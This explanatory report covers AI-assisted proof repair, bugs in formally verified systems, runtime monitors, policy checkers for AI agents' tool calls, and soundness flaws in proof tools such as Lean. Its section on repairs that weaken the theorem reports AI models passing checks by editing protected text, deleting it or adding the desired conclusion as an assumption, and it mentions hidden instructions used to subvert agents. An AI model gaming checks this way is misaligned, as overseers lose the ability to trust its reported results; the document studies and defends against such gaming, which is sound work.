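Ugare and colleagues point out that even the 2% change alters a network more than rounding or light retraining usually does, so IVAN should work for small updates. If the company trains a new network from scratch, its units won't correspond to those in the old one, and the old splits are unlikely to help. The image classifiers and ACAS Xu networks in these tests had fewer than 10,000 units each, and a two- to fourfold speed-up would not make it feasible to verify a language model.

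*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) addresses the case where the network stays the same but the question about it changes. The method records combinations of active and inactive units that can't occur, so the verifier doesn't have to rule them out again. In the small network, for example, *h*₂ can't be on while *h*₁ is off. Retraining could make an impossible combination possible, so a verifier can't reuse these records on a retrained network without rechecking them.

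### AI that repairs proofs

Ochem had put off repairing his SPARK proof for years because he expected it to take several days of focused work. In 2026 he gave the job to an AI agent, with a few general hints. The agent finished in about an hour, most of which it spent running the prover. He then had the agent simplify the proof so that the prover could run with a time limit of 120 seconds instead of 600.

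This is a single case from a company that sells the tools. The code was also a good candidate for AI repair, because its annotations already explained much of why it was correct. Ochem published the agent's changes, but he doesn't mention checking that the specification was unchanged.

*CAPRI* (Woodcock, Leite et al., 2026) reports a controlled test with 12 broken Isabelle proofs. Six had failed during development, and the researchers created the other six by deleting working proofs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced valid repairs in 138 of 180 runs. It succeeded in 22 of 36 runs with a single attempt and no error message, and in 31 of 36 with Isabelle's error messages and up to four attempts.

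In that four-attempt set-up, the model restored the deleted proofs in all 18 runs but repaired the real failures in only 13 of 18. It could not repair one of the real failures in any set-up. The test is small, and all the proofs came from the researchers' own projects, so the overall success rate is weak evidence about other software. The difference between the two groups is a reason to distrust benchmarks made up only of deleted proofs.

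Many repairs don't need AI. When a proof broke because code had been moved into a helper function, Mandiga and Li tried adding the helper's name to the existing proof step. This fixed 109 of 139 eligible failures, and a short program could make the change automatically.

It may not matter much whether an AI repairs the old proof or writes a new one. *VeriPy Source-Preserving Verification and Compatibility Checking for Python Components* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Astra tried to verify 12 updates to Python components, twice each with the old proof and twice each without it. It proved the updated code correct in 14 of 24 trials with the old proof and 10 of 24 without it. The whole difference came from one component, whose old proof also contained useful details about a library. When the researchers gave the model those details in both sets of trials, the difference disappeared.

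If new proofs are as easy to get as repairs, a team can discard a broken proof of 600,000 lines without understanding it. But with a limit of three responses per trial, the model failed in at least 10 of the 24 trials, whether it was repairing a proof or writing a new one. None of these tests followed a large verified system through several years of changes, as the seL4 team did, so they can't show how well an AI would update proofs after a change like the addition of reply capabilities.

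Some agents repair the program as well as its proofs. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) presents a system that corrects bugs in a verified compiler and updates the affected proofs. Its repairs can also change the formal description of what programs mean. The compiler's theorem depends on that description, so a person needs to know when it changes.

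### Repairs that weaken the theorem

An agent can also make a proof succeed by changing the statement, as Kimi did in the CLEVER audit. In the CAPRI test, Isabelle accepted 144 final results, and in six of them the model had changed text it wasn't allowed to touch. In one case it added the desired conclusion as an assumption. For the payment checker, the result would be:

*If no payment above 500 euros leaves without approval, then no payment above 500 euros leaves without approval.*

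In one of the six cases, Isabelle correctly accepted a theorem that was true but useless. In the other five, the model deleted protected text around the proof. All six happened when the model could edit the whole file and try repeatedly, and they made up 8.7% of the results Isabelle accepted under those conditions.

Woodcock and colleagues used a small program to detect repairs that changed the theorem or skipped its proof. The program compares the files before and after the repair. Everything outside a marked region must match byte for byte, the theorem must still be there, and the repair may not contain commands that skip a proof. A repair counts only if it passes this comparison and Isabelle accepts the proof. They also tried having the model return only the proof, so that it could not change the theorem statement, and it succeeded in 29 of 36 runs instead of 31.

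Locking every specification can make a proof impossible to finish. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an agent wrote specifications for internal parts of the code, and an early rule prevented it from changing them between rounds. One run stopped with 47 steps unproved, at least two of which were impossible to prove because the agent's specifications were false. The researchers then let the agent correct the internal specifications but kept the program and its public interface fixed. This seems sensible, because weakening an internal specification can't weaken the final theorem. If the weaker specification no longer supports the theorem, the final proof fails.

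*Event-B Agent* (2026) gives the AI more freedom. One of its standard repairs adds a missing fact to the model as an axiom and uses it in the proof, which is similar to the edit CAPRI rejected. This can be the right repair if, for example, someone forgot to state that payment amounts are never negative. The tool reruns all the proofs after each change to the model, but that can't establish that the new axiom is true of the real system.

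A series of small edits, each accepted individually, can also change the task without anyone deciding to change it. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this "theory drift." *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes using an agent to maintain proofs about a garbage collector, a program that frees unused memory. It warns that a new precondition or a quietly weakened theorem can make a valid proof certify the wrong property.

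When a repair has to touch the statement, a proof tool can check whether the new theorem is at least as strong as the old one. Suppose the old theorem says that *S* holds in every run where the assumptions *A* hold, and the new one says the same about *S′* and *A′*, for the same model. Two things must then be true of every run *r*:

- *If A(r), then A′(r)*, so the repair hasn't added assumptions.
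- *If S′(r), then S(r)*, so it hasn't weakened the conclusion.

Together, these checks and the new theorem imply the old theorem, because *A* implies *A′*, *A′* implies *S′*, and *S′* implies *S*. The useless payment theorem fails the first check because its *A′* includes the conclusion, which *A* alone doesn't imply.

Hickey (2026) uses a related check in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*. His agents must prove that each main theorem implies a simpler statement that a person can read, such as "a payment of 501 euros without approval never leaves the account". If a repair weakens the theorem too far, this second proof fails, but the check misses any weakening that the simpler statement doesn't cover. His rules also forbid the agents that write proofs from weakening a statement to make it provable. He reports that no incorrect proof entered his records in two weeks of work on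 the mathematics, but he is describing his own project and is a specialist in formal methods.

All these checks will reject some changes the company wants. If the company raises its limit to 800 euros, the new theorem no longer implies the old one, and someone has to read and approve the new statement. If agents propose such changes several times a week, reading them carefully could take more work than repairing the proofs.

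## Whether verified checkers can be fitted into existing systems

Even with an up-to-date proof, the payment checker relies on ordinary, unproved code to receive requests over a network, look up approvals in a database and send instructions to the bank. The proof assumes that this code behaves in certain ways, but usually nothing enforces those assumptions.

Some assumptions are about the programs that call the proved code, as with the search function that works only on sorted lists, and others are about the code it calls. Brugger and colleagues explain that when proved code uses an unproved library, someone may have to specify how the library should behave, and the proof then relies on that unverified specification. Suppose the checker calls a library function to find out whether an approval has already been used. The function should return "no" only if it has searched the records and found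 no earlier use. If it also returns "no" when the database is too busy to respond, someone can use the same approval twice. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the library never does this.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) looked for faults like this in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each system keeps copies of data on several computers, and the copies must stay consistent even if messages go missing or a computer crashes. The developers of all three had machine-checked proofs that their code did this correctly.

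The researchers read the code, specifications and documentation to find out what each proof assumed, then tried to make those assumptions fail. They built a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network messages, cut disk writes short and made the operating system report errors. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two, and they also checked all three for bugs already known from unverified systems. They found 16 bugs, 11 of them in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the operating system.

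| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, communication | 5 | A duplicated message brings back an old value |
| Shim layer, disk | 3 | A crash while saving a snapshot loses data |
| Shim layer, resource limits | 3 | A long list of missed updates crashes a server |
| Specification | 2 | Nothing requires a request to take effect only once |
| Verification tools | 3 | The build tool treats a crashed prover as a success |
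| Protocols | 0 | |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers sent updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate messages. In one test, a user stored the value "NA" and then replaced it with "Request". A second user read "Request" and posted a reply. The network then delivered the "NA" update again, and a third user saw the reply next to "NA". The proof was supposed to rule out an effect appearing without its cause, as the reply did here. In the payment system, a duplicated instruction could make the system pay an approved invoice for 5,000 euros twice, when the approval covered only one payment.

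Verdi used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check users' data for them, so a user could hide a second command inside the first. If the code between the checker and the bank had this flaw, a supplier could put a line break and another payment instruction in its company name. The bank would then make two payments when the checker had approved only one.

Another Verdi bug resembles the busy database case. After a crash, a server tried to open its saved data. If the operating system returned a temporary error, such as too many open files, the server proceeded as if no saved data existed and answered requests without it.

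One crash occurred in code that Verdi's tools generated from a proved function. The function listed the updates that a lagging computer had missed, and it ran out of memory when the computer was more than 500,000 requests behind. The proof covered the function's result but not the memory it needed. Nine of the 11 shim-layer bugs could make a server crash or hang, which is serious for systems meant to keep working when a computer fails.

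The specification bugs would have let faulty programs pass, though they didn't cause wrong results. IronFleet's code recognised repeated requests, but its specification didn't require this, so the proof still succeeded after the researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines. In Chapar, a check in an example program only repeated a condition the program had already tested, so it could never fail.

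All three bugs in the verification tools were outside the part that reasons about proofs. The IronFleet package combined a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover crashed at startup. The build tool stopped reading the output after a message reporting no errors and missed the next line, which reported the crash. As a result, it accepted any program, including one that asserted a falsehood.

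The proofs did prevent mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement. The researchers searched for more than eight months and found no protocol bugs, but a one-year sample of bug reports from four unverified systems included 12, with at least one in each system. Fonseca and colleagues explain that a proved component can violate its specification only if its developers make a mistake in the code and a matching mistake in the specification or verifier that hides it.

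A protocol proof would also not cover most of the bugs in the sample. The 12 protocol bugs were about 2% of the 555, while 390 were in storage and management tools. Fonseca and colleagues warn against comparing the totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have far more users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Jones (2017) objected that the comparison should be with systems checked by other techniques. He wanted to know which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources, which can't be determined from the study.

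The developers confirmed every problem reported to them, although IronFleet's didn't consider the gap in their specification a bug. Chapar's developers replied, correctly, that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but that doesn't help someone who runs the program on a network that loses messages.

Three research prototypes are a small sample, but the location of their bugs suggests that testing is a practical remedy. The bugs were in specifications, shim layers and auxiliary tools, which typically came to only a few hundred lines, few enough for a team to test thoroughly. The researchers' test kit detects 13 of the 16 bugs. They found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproved components.

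### A monitor that takes over the controls

One way to place a checker around an AI is the Simplex architecture, which lets the AI control a machine until the machine gets close to danger, then switches to a simple controller that engineers have proved safe. *GURU* (2026) traces it to a 2001 paper by Sha and mentions later uses in flight control and spacecraft. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for learned controllers because nobody can yet completely verify realistic systems that contain them.

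The same idea already protects human pilots. In May 2016, a student flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce the method.

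The monitor has to switch before the danger becomes unavoidable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. It hasn't crashed, but no controller can save it. Let *d* be the car's distance from the wall, *v* its speed towards it and *b* its braking rate. The car can stop in time if

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) ≥ 0,

because *v*²/(2*b*) is its stopping distance. The monitor lets the AI drive while *h* is above a small margin and applies the brakes when *h* reaches it. Under full braking, *d* shrinks at the rate *v*, and so does the stopping distance, so *h* stays the same. When the car stops, the stopping distance is zero and *d* equals *h*. The car therefore stops with exactly the margin left, whatever the AI was doing before.

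A car travelling at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour) and braking at 8 metres per second squared stops in 25 metres. A real monitor needs a larger margin because it checks only at intervals. If it checks every tenth of a second and the AI could be accelerating the car at 3 metres per second squared, the car could speed up for another tenth of a second before braking, which raises the distance needed to 27.8 metres.

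Like the payment theorem, this guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI behaves, but it does assume that the monitor receives the correct speed and distance. If the speed sensor reads 15 metres a second when the car is doing 20, the monitor calculates a stopping distance of 14 metres and, leaving the margin aside, doesn't brake until the wall is that close. The car then hits the wall at about 48 kilometres an hour.

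Auto GCAS monitors its own inputs. Hobbs and colleagues mention checks that data are within a plausible range and that components are still sending a regular signal. If a subsystem it depends on has failed, Auto GCAS is not allowed to take over, because faulty navigation data could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

Few machines have a stopping formula as simple as the car's. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in designing such systems. Its method for self-driving cars calculates in real time everywhere the car could go, and switches if that area contains an obstacle or overlaps with where another car could go. Auto GCAS instead predicts the path of its own recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. Predictions like this become less reliable the further ahead they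 extend.

The backup controller can also be hard to prove safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system runs. In a case study with groups of F-16s, the aircraft provably avoided collisions even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands. The guarantee still depends on the checks using an accurate model of how the aircraft move.

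An AI agent that works with software usually has a simpler backup, which is to block the action. But blocking an action isn't always safe. Suppose an agent cancels a customer's flight to book a better one, and the checker then blocks the new booking, leaving the customer with no flight. Like the car close to the wall, the agent broke no rule until it was too late to avoid the harm. The checker should have blocked the cancellation unless it would also allow the new booking.

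### Checking an agent's tool calls

In December 2025, AWS released a preview of its Cedar policy checks for agents as part of its AgentCore service. An AWS representative told VentureBeat that the company put the policy outside the agent because attackers try to subvert an agent's reasoning with hidden instructions (*AWS goes beyond prompt level safety with automated reasoning in AgentCore*).

Cedar decides on one request at a time, for example whether a particular agent may use the refund tool for 490 euros. *VIGIL* (2026) argues that rules for agents often need more context, including the order of earlier calls and what the tools returned. Sistla and colleagues compare policy languages using an example in which an agent may upload a report but must not leak a list of servers. Their Cedar rule permits uploads of the report file, so on its own it would still permit the upload if the agent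 had first copied the server list into that file. Dogwood, another language they compare, can forbid the upload of any file that was copied from the list and hasn't been rewritten since.

*Sapien* (2026) goes further and checks the whole sequence of calls. It allows a call only if the sequence up to and including that call could be the start of one the policy accepts. But it uses a language model to judge some conditions, which are written in ordinary language, and no proof covers the model's answers.

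A checker that remembers earlier calls also has to keep its memory consistent. Suppose the company runs two copies of the payment checker for speed, and unapproved payments so far today total 490 euros. Two more requests for 490 arrive together, one at each copy. Each copy reads the total as 490, calculates 980, and allows its payment. The real total is now 1,470, above the daily limit of 1,000. The copies have to take turns updating the total to prevent this, which slows them down. None of the three systems Fonseca and colleagues studied had to handle a closely related problem, several threads sharing memory on one machine.

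The checker also needs the identity of the person the agent is working for. Help Net Security's *AWS limits AI agents' data access, even when manipulated* (2026) describes a design in which sales and finance staff use the same agent. Each request to the database includes the employee's identity, and the database itself blocks salespeople from finance records. An attacker who takes control of the agent gains no access that the employee didn't already have. The protection is weaker for searches of shared documents, where the application filters the results. AWS recommends separate document collections for companies that need strict isolation.

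### From a written policy to a formal rule

Most companies have their rules in handbooks and emails, not in Cedar. S&P Global (2026) reported in January that AWS was previewing a feature that turns a policy in ordinary language into Cedar. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes one way to do this:

1. A program reads the definitions of the agent's tools and lists the actions and fields that a rule may mention.
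2. A language model receives this list, the agent's instructions and the company's policy documents, and writes Cedar rules.
3. Critics examine the rules, and the model revises them until they reach a set quality.

An ordinary program can use the list from the first step to catch some mistakes. For example, if the payment tool calls its field *amount* and the model writes *total*, the program can reject the rule. It can't detect a slip like the one in AWS's refund example, "less than 500" for "500 or less", because both are valid Cedar. The critics may notice the slip, but their approval doesn't prove that the rule is correct. The handbook may also be vague. For example, "Large payments need approval" leaves the model to choose a number.

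Once someone has corrected the rule, checking a tool call requires no further translation, because the call already contains *amount = 490* as data. AWS also sells a product called Automated Reasoning checks, which checks the text of an AI's answers. It has to translate each answer into logical statements before it can compare them with the policy, so any answer could be mistranslated.

AWS's *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy* warns that translating natural language into logic can give inconsistent results if two variables have similar meanings. Suppose a payment policy has the variables *approved* and *authorised*, but its rule mentions only *approved*. If an answer says that a manager authorised the payment, the translation may set *authorised* instead, and the check then fails to find the approval. The logic is sound whichever variable is set, but it may be applied to a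 mistranslation of the answer.

AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced the product's general release, and AWS's *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026) repeated the 99% figure and called the result "provable assurance". But AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to "unambiguous translations" from ordinary language into logic, so accuracy could be much lower for a customer whose questions and policies are ambiguous. The 99% is also AWS's own claim about its product, and "up to" makes it an upper limit.

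AWS has since added features that help people find translation errors. Each rule now comes with a reference to its source passage, so reviewers can compare the two. Customers told the company that repeatedly adjusting their policies was their biggest difficulty, and in June 2026 it introduced automated ways to improve them (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*). When a test fails, the software proposes corrections, and the customer has to approve each one.

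In December 2026 AWS previewed Greenlight, which turns rules written in ordinary language into rules that agents can't skip. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026), a trade site's summary based on Amazon's briefing and press coverage, points out that "deterministic" describes how the service enforces the rules, not whether they are right. Its example is "never share customer data", which is easy to write and hard to test. A delivery company needs the customer's address, so the formal rule has to define which sharing is forbidden.

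Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard, a checker they designed themselves, on simulated customer service. It stopped every call its policy forbade, and when it also explained its refusals to the agents, the agents' success at their tasks didn't change significantly. The result supports the general approach, but it isn't an independent test of any AWS product.

### Delay, false alarms and outages

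A computer can compare an amount with 500 almost instantly, but checking text takes longer. AWS's *How Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock transform generative AI compliance* reports that one education company cut its response time from between 8 and 13 seconds to 1.5 seconds. If a 100-step task had the same delay at every step, it would take 13 to 22 minutes longer at the original speed and two and a half minutes longer at the improved speed. A customer in a chat might accept a 1.5-second delay, but a check that slow would be useless for a car or an aircraft.

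False alarms can cost more than delay. A proved checker applies its rule correctly, but the rule may forbid something the company wants, or the data may be wrong. Suppose the checker wrongly blocks 1% of legitimate actions, and each block is independent of the others. The chance that a task of 100 actions finishes without interruption is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 37%.

To give such a task a 90% chance, the company would have to reduce the rate to about 0.1%.

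In practice, false blocks are rarely independent. If a rule wrongly blocks one supplier's unusual invoices, it will probably do so every time. In the extreme case, the checker blocks every action in one task out of 100 and none in the others. The false-block rate is still 1%, but 99% of tasks finish without interruption. A company should therefore measure interrupted tasks as well as blocked actions. It also matters whether the agent can recover from a block by itself, which LeanGuard's feedback is meant to help with.

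If a person has to review each blocked action, most of that work may be wasted. If one action in 10,000 is forbidden and the checker blocks it along with about 100 legitimate ones, about 99% of the reviewer's cases are false alarms. After a few weeks, the reviewer may start approving everything.

The designers of Auto GCAS were so concerned about unnecessary interventions that they ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One pilot said a single unnecessary manoeuvre would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. So researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded from this that pilots wouldn't find the system a nuisance if it waited until less than 1.5 seconds remained to avoid a crash. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety margins for low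 flying, or switch the system off.

An AI agent shouldn't be able to switch off its checker, but the company using the agent can, and false alarms give it a reason to. If the company loosens the checker's rules to avoid complaints, the checker becomes more likely to miss a forbidden action. Hobbs and colleagues say the right balance between false alarms and missed actions depends on the consequences of each. Lift doors, for example, should reopen at the slightest sign of a person, because a false alarm delays the lift by only a few seconds.

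The company must also decide what happens when the checker isn't running. If the gateway blocks all payments until the checker is running again, the theorem still holds but suppliers don't get paid. A service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. If the gateway lets payments through, an attacker has a reason to crash the checker first. Blocking is usually better for payments, as long as a person can make urgent ones by hand. Auto GCAS does the opposite and leaves the pilot in control, because a wrong automatic manoeuvre could be fatal.

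A second copy of the checker helps if a computer fails, but not if both copies share a bug. *GURU* reports that in nuclear control systems, the main worry about common-cause failures is software faults present in every identical copy, and that the usual defence is to use different designs. A second design for a verified checker would need its own specification, proof and shim layer.

### Engineers, build tools and old systems

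A checker that works well can still fail if engineers won't use it. One of the 29 practitioners interviewed by Brugger and colleagues said "you cannot ask engineers to change completely" the way they work. Nine had to alter their programs because the verification tool didn't support a language feature they used. The unsupported features included floating-point arithmetic, the usual way computers calculate with fractions.

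Some teams avoid this by writing the program in a language designed for proof and generating ordinary code from it. One interviewee reported that engineering teams refused to accept the generated code: "It looks horrible. No human would write this." Their objection was practical, since engineers will find it hard to fix code they can't read in an emergency. Other tools keep the engineers' own code but add proof annotations between the lines, which an interviewee said engineers see as pollution.

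Proof tools can also be hard to combine in one build. Klaus and colleagues wanted to translate Rust code into Lean and prove it correct using existing mathematical libraries. At first they couldn't build a project that used tools from more than one source because each required a different version of Lean, so the maintainers had to coordinate their releases. In another case, two libraries used the same name for different lemmas, so no file could import both until the team corrected one of them.

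Their translation tools also couldn't handle some of the production code, including calls to outside libraries and functions written to work with many types of number. For one cryptographic function, the team wrote a simpler version for a single type and proved that version correct. They consider the two versions equivalent, but the Lean proof doesn't establish this because the tool couldn't translate the original into Lean. Someone must therefore check that the simpler version still matches whenever the original changes.

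Proofs from different projects are also hard to combine. According to Galois' *Formal Verification Has Become Essential*, researchers have written dozens of incompatible mathematical descriptions of the C language. If one team proves a checker correct using one description and another team proves a database correct using a different one, nobody can simply combine the two theorems into one about the whole system. Galois wants shared descriptions covering everything from source code to hardware, and expects AI to speed up writing them.

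Old systems often make it hard to ensure that every action reaches the checker. AWS's design for sales and finance staff requires each service to accept the employee's identity and enforce its own limits, but an old accounting program may have one shared password and no way to tell users apart. KBY Technologies says that an agent running under a broad account inherits all of that account's access, and that a company can't control an agent it doesn't know exists.

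The most direct solution for the payment system is to change the bank password and give the new one only to the checker. Payments will then fail in any program that used to pay directly, such as the old payroll script, and the company will discover this when salaries are next due.

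## Whether the proof tools themselves can be trusted

Suppose the company writes its payment checker in Lean, proves the theorem there and sends every payment through the checker. The company still relies on the software that accepted the proof and on the machine that runs the checker. These make up most of the trusted base, and the damage an error does depends on where it occurs.

| Part | What it does | What an error there does to the guarantee |
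|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Decides whether the proof is valid | The theorem may be false |
| Translation into logic | Turns the code into the formulas the proof is about | The theorem is true, but about a different program |
| Compiler | Turns the code into machine instructions | The computer runs something other than the proved code |
| Runtime | Supplies memory and files while the program runs | A correct program can crash, or an attacker can take it over |
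| Hardware | Carries out the instructions | Any result can be wrong, including the kernel's verdict |

### From the theorem to the machine

In principle, a kernel error is the worst kind, because anyone who can prove one contradiction can prove any statement. Suppose the kernel accepts both *P* and *not P*. From *P* it follows that "*P*, or every payment is approved". Since *not P* rules out the first half, it follows that every payment is approved. The same two steps prove any other statement. Lean's developers call such a contradiction a proof of False.

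An error in translation leaves the theorem true but irrelevant to the running program. Suppose the checker stores amounts in cents as 32-bit numbers, which start again from zero at 2<sup>32</sup>, while the translation treats them as whole numbers of any size. A payment of 42,949,673.96 euros is 2<sup>32</sup> + 100 cents, so the running program reads it as one euro and allows it. The proof doesn't cover this case, because the numbers it describes don't wrap around. Verifiers that treat a neural network's rounded numbers as exact have a similar flaw.

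A compiler can go wrong even if the translation is right. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that a Lean function for extracting part of a text gave different results in its logical definition and its compiled version. For a position extremely far beyond the end of the text, the logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole text. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and rely on the answer, so the firm could prove both results, derive a contradiction and use it to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem.

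The kernel wasn't at fault. A proof that relies on compiled code adds the compiler to the trusted base, and Lean shows this as an extra axiom when a user checks what the theorem depends on. But a program gives no warning when it runs a function whose compiled version disagrees with its logical definition, even though the proof is only about the definition. The Lean team fixed a related memory error about three hours after the report and the disagreement within five days.

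One solution is CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Its theorem states, roughly, that the compiled program does only what the source program allows, provided the source avoids operations that the C standard leaves undefined. So if every run of the source program satisfies the payment rule, every run of the machine code does too. Another solution is to prove properties of the machine code directly, as in seL4 and Anthropic's no-crash proofs.

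Proofs about software also depend on the hardware behaving as modelled. In 2018 researchers published Spectre and Meltdown, attacks on processors that guess which instructions will come next and start on them early. The guesses leave traces that can reveal another program's secrets. Alan Coopersmith of Oracle, in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs* (2026), a message to a security mailing list, points out that formal proofs gave no protection, because the processors behaved differently from the models. seL4's developers exclude timing from their proof about secrets, so these attacks didn't contradict their theorem, but the theorem doesn't rule out passwords leaking this way.

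### What 105 million tests found in lean-zip

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote a version of the compression library zlib in Lean and proved it correct. One of the main theorems about this program, lean-zip, was:

*For all data smaller than one gigabyte, decompress(compress(data)) = data.*

This theorem alone would also hold if the compressor and decompressor both returned their input unchanged. The agents also proved other properties, including facts about the compression format, and the program passed zlib's tests.

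kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break lean-zip in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't give up on code it believed to be flawless, and told it to find vulnerabilities. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, wrote 48 hostile files by hand, and used tools that detect memory errors. In 105,823,818 runs it found no memory error in the proved application code, but it did find two bugs elsewhere.

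One bug was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + *n* bytes. Sizes are 64-bit numbers, so when the size given in a file was 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the sum wrapped around to 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and then tried to read far more data into that space. A 156-byte file could trigger the overflow, and every version of Lean 4 up to then had the flaw.

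The other bug was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no theorems proved about it. This code requested as much memory as the size listed in the file, without checking that size, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes crashed it. An ordinary unzip program first compares the listed size with the actual file.

Some programmers objected to the blog post's title. They argued that the proof was correct and that a bug in the runtime didn't refute it, just as a bug in the operating system wouldn't. Others replied that users run the whole program, and that someone whose data is stolen doesn't care which layer failed.

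Each side is right under its own definition of "the program". The overflow violated one of the theorem's assumptions, but the theorem is still true. Calling the whole package verified is a mistake. A Lean presentation from June 2026 still included the claim that the AI had "proved the code correct". That's fair for the compression code, but a reader could easily think it also covered the archive code.

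The 105 million runs are also weaker evidence for the value of proofs than they look, because Lean prevents most memory errors even in programs without theorems, and the unproved archive code had no memory error of its own either. A fuzzer that checks only for crashes won't detect a decompressor that returns the wrong file.

An older study is better evidence on wrong results. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results to detect compilers that silently produced wrong code. According to kirancodes.me, they found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. Many compiler bugs tend to occur in optimisation, so this was a demanding test of the verified part.

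### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

Neither lean-zip bug was in the kernel, and no false theorem resulted. Three months later Lean's kernel accepted one.

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody has proved or disproved the conjecture, but on 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" that Lean accepted.

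According to the developers' account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the kernel skipped a check on one part of certain complicated type definitions. This meant a definition that made no sense could get through. Lean normally catches such definitions before they reach the kernel, so only a program that sent one to the kernel directly could exploit the gap. The flaw was in the kernel's code and did not affect Lean's logic.

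On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False and reported it. The developers proposed a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day.

Kumar's disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. nanoda checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated flaw let the proof through. Jeremy Chen had reported that flaw, and it was fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

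The flaw also defeated Lean's strictest check, a tool called comparator. Lean's manual recommends it for malicious proofs, which are designed to fool the system, as opposed to honest ones, which may contain mistakes. The manual treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The user writes the theorem statement, and comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, runs it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and confirms that it proves the user's statement. This stops a proof from changing what the theorem means, but when the manual was written, comparator used only Lean's own kernel and so inherited the kernel's flaws. Comparator can now run nanoda as well.

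### The flaws that followed

People found more flaws within weeks. Patrick Hulin discovered one with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Lean's developers fixed it on 22 July. The release notes of 10 August list five soundness bugs and a possible sixth, including the two from July. Only two of those listed could get a false proof past comparator.

On 14 September, Lean's developers fixed three more bugs that allowed a proof of False. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models. Two were in the kernel, and the independent checker nanoda also accepted a false proof that relied on one of them. The third was in the runtime, which counts how many parts of a program are using each piece of memory. If the count exceeded what a 32-bit number can hold, the runtime could free memory still in use. An attacker could exploit this to produce a false proof on a computer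 with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory.

That third flaw complicates one defence of lean-zip, that a bug in the runtime doesn't affect Lean's proofs. Lean's official kernel also uses the runtime, so corrupted memory can change whether it accepts a proof. The kernel also relies on an outside library for arithmetic with large numbers. Lean's build process now rejects older versions of that library because their bugs could make Lean accept false results.

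Rocq, the proof assistant that checked Anthropic's no-crash proofs, has had problems like Lean's. People reported seven bugs in its kernel in March 2026. We can't tell from these counts which assistant is safer, because they depend heavily on how hard people have looked for bugs. AI models have made looking much easier, so a run of bug reports can mean that a kernel is getting better.

### Small kernels and second checkers

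The oldest defence is to keep the kernel small enough for people to read. Metamath's 350-line checker is an extreme example. Lean's kernel also handles complicated data types and calculates with large numbers, which keeps proofs shorter and faster to check but leaves more room for bugs. The Collatz flaw was in the kernel's treatment of data types.

Another defence is to check each proof with several programs that different people wrote. The Lean Kernel Arena website runs such checkers on a shared set of valid and invalid proofs. It had five checkers in February 2026, according to Breitner (2026), who set it up. By late November it had 36 entries, some of them versions of the same program.

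Lean's official kernel rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the November results, while nine of the 36 entries accepted at least one. A perfect score rules out only the mistakes someone thought to test for, and the official kernel would have had trouble with some of these proofs a few months earlier. The shared tests are still useful because a flaw found in one checker can become a test for the others.

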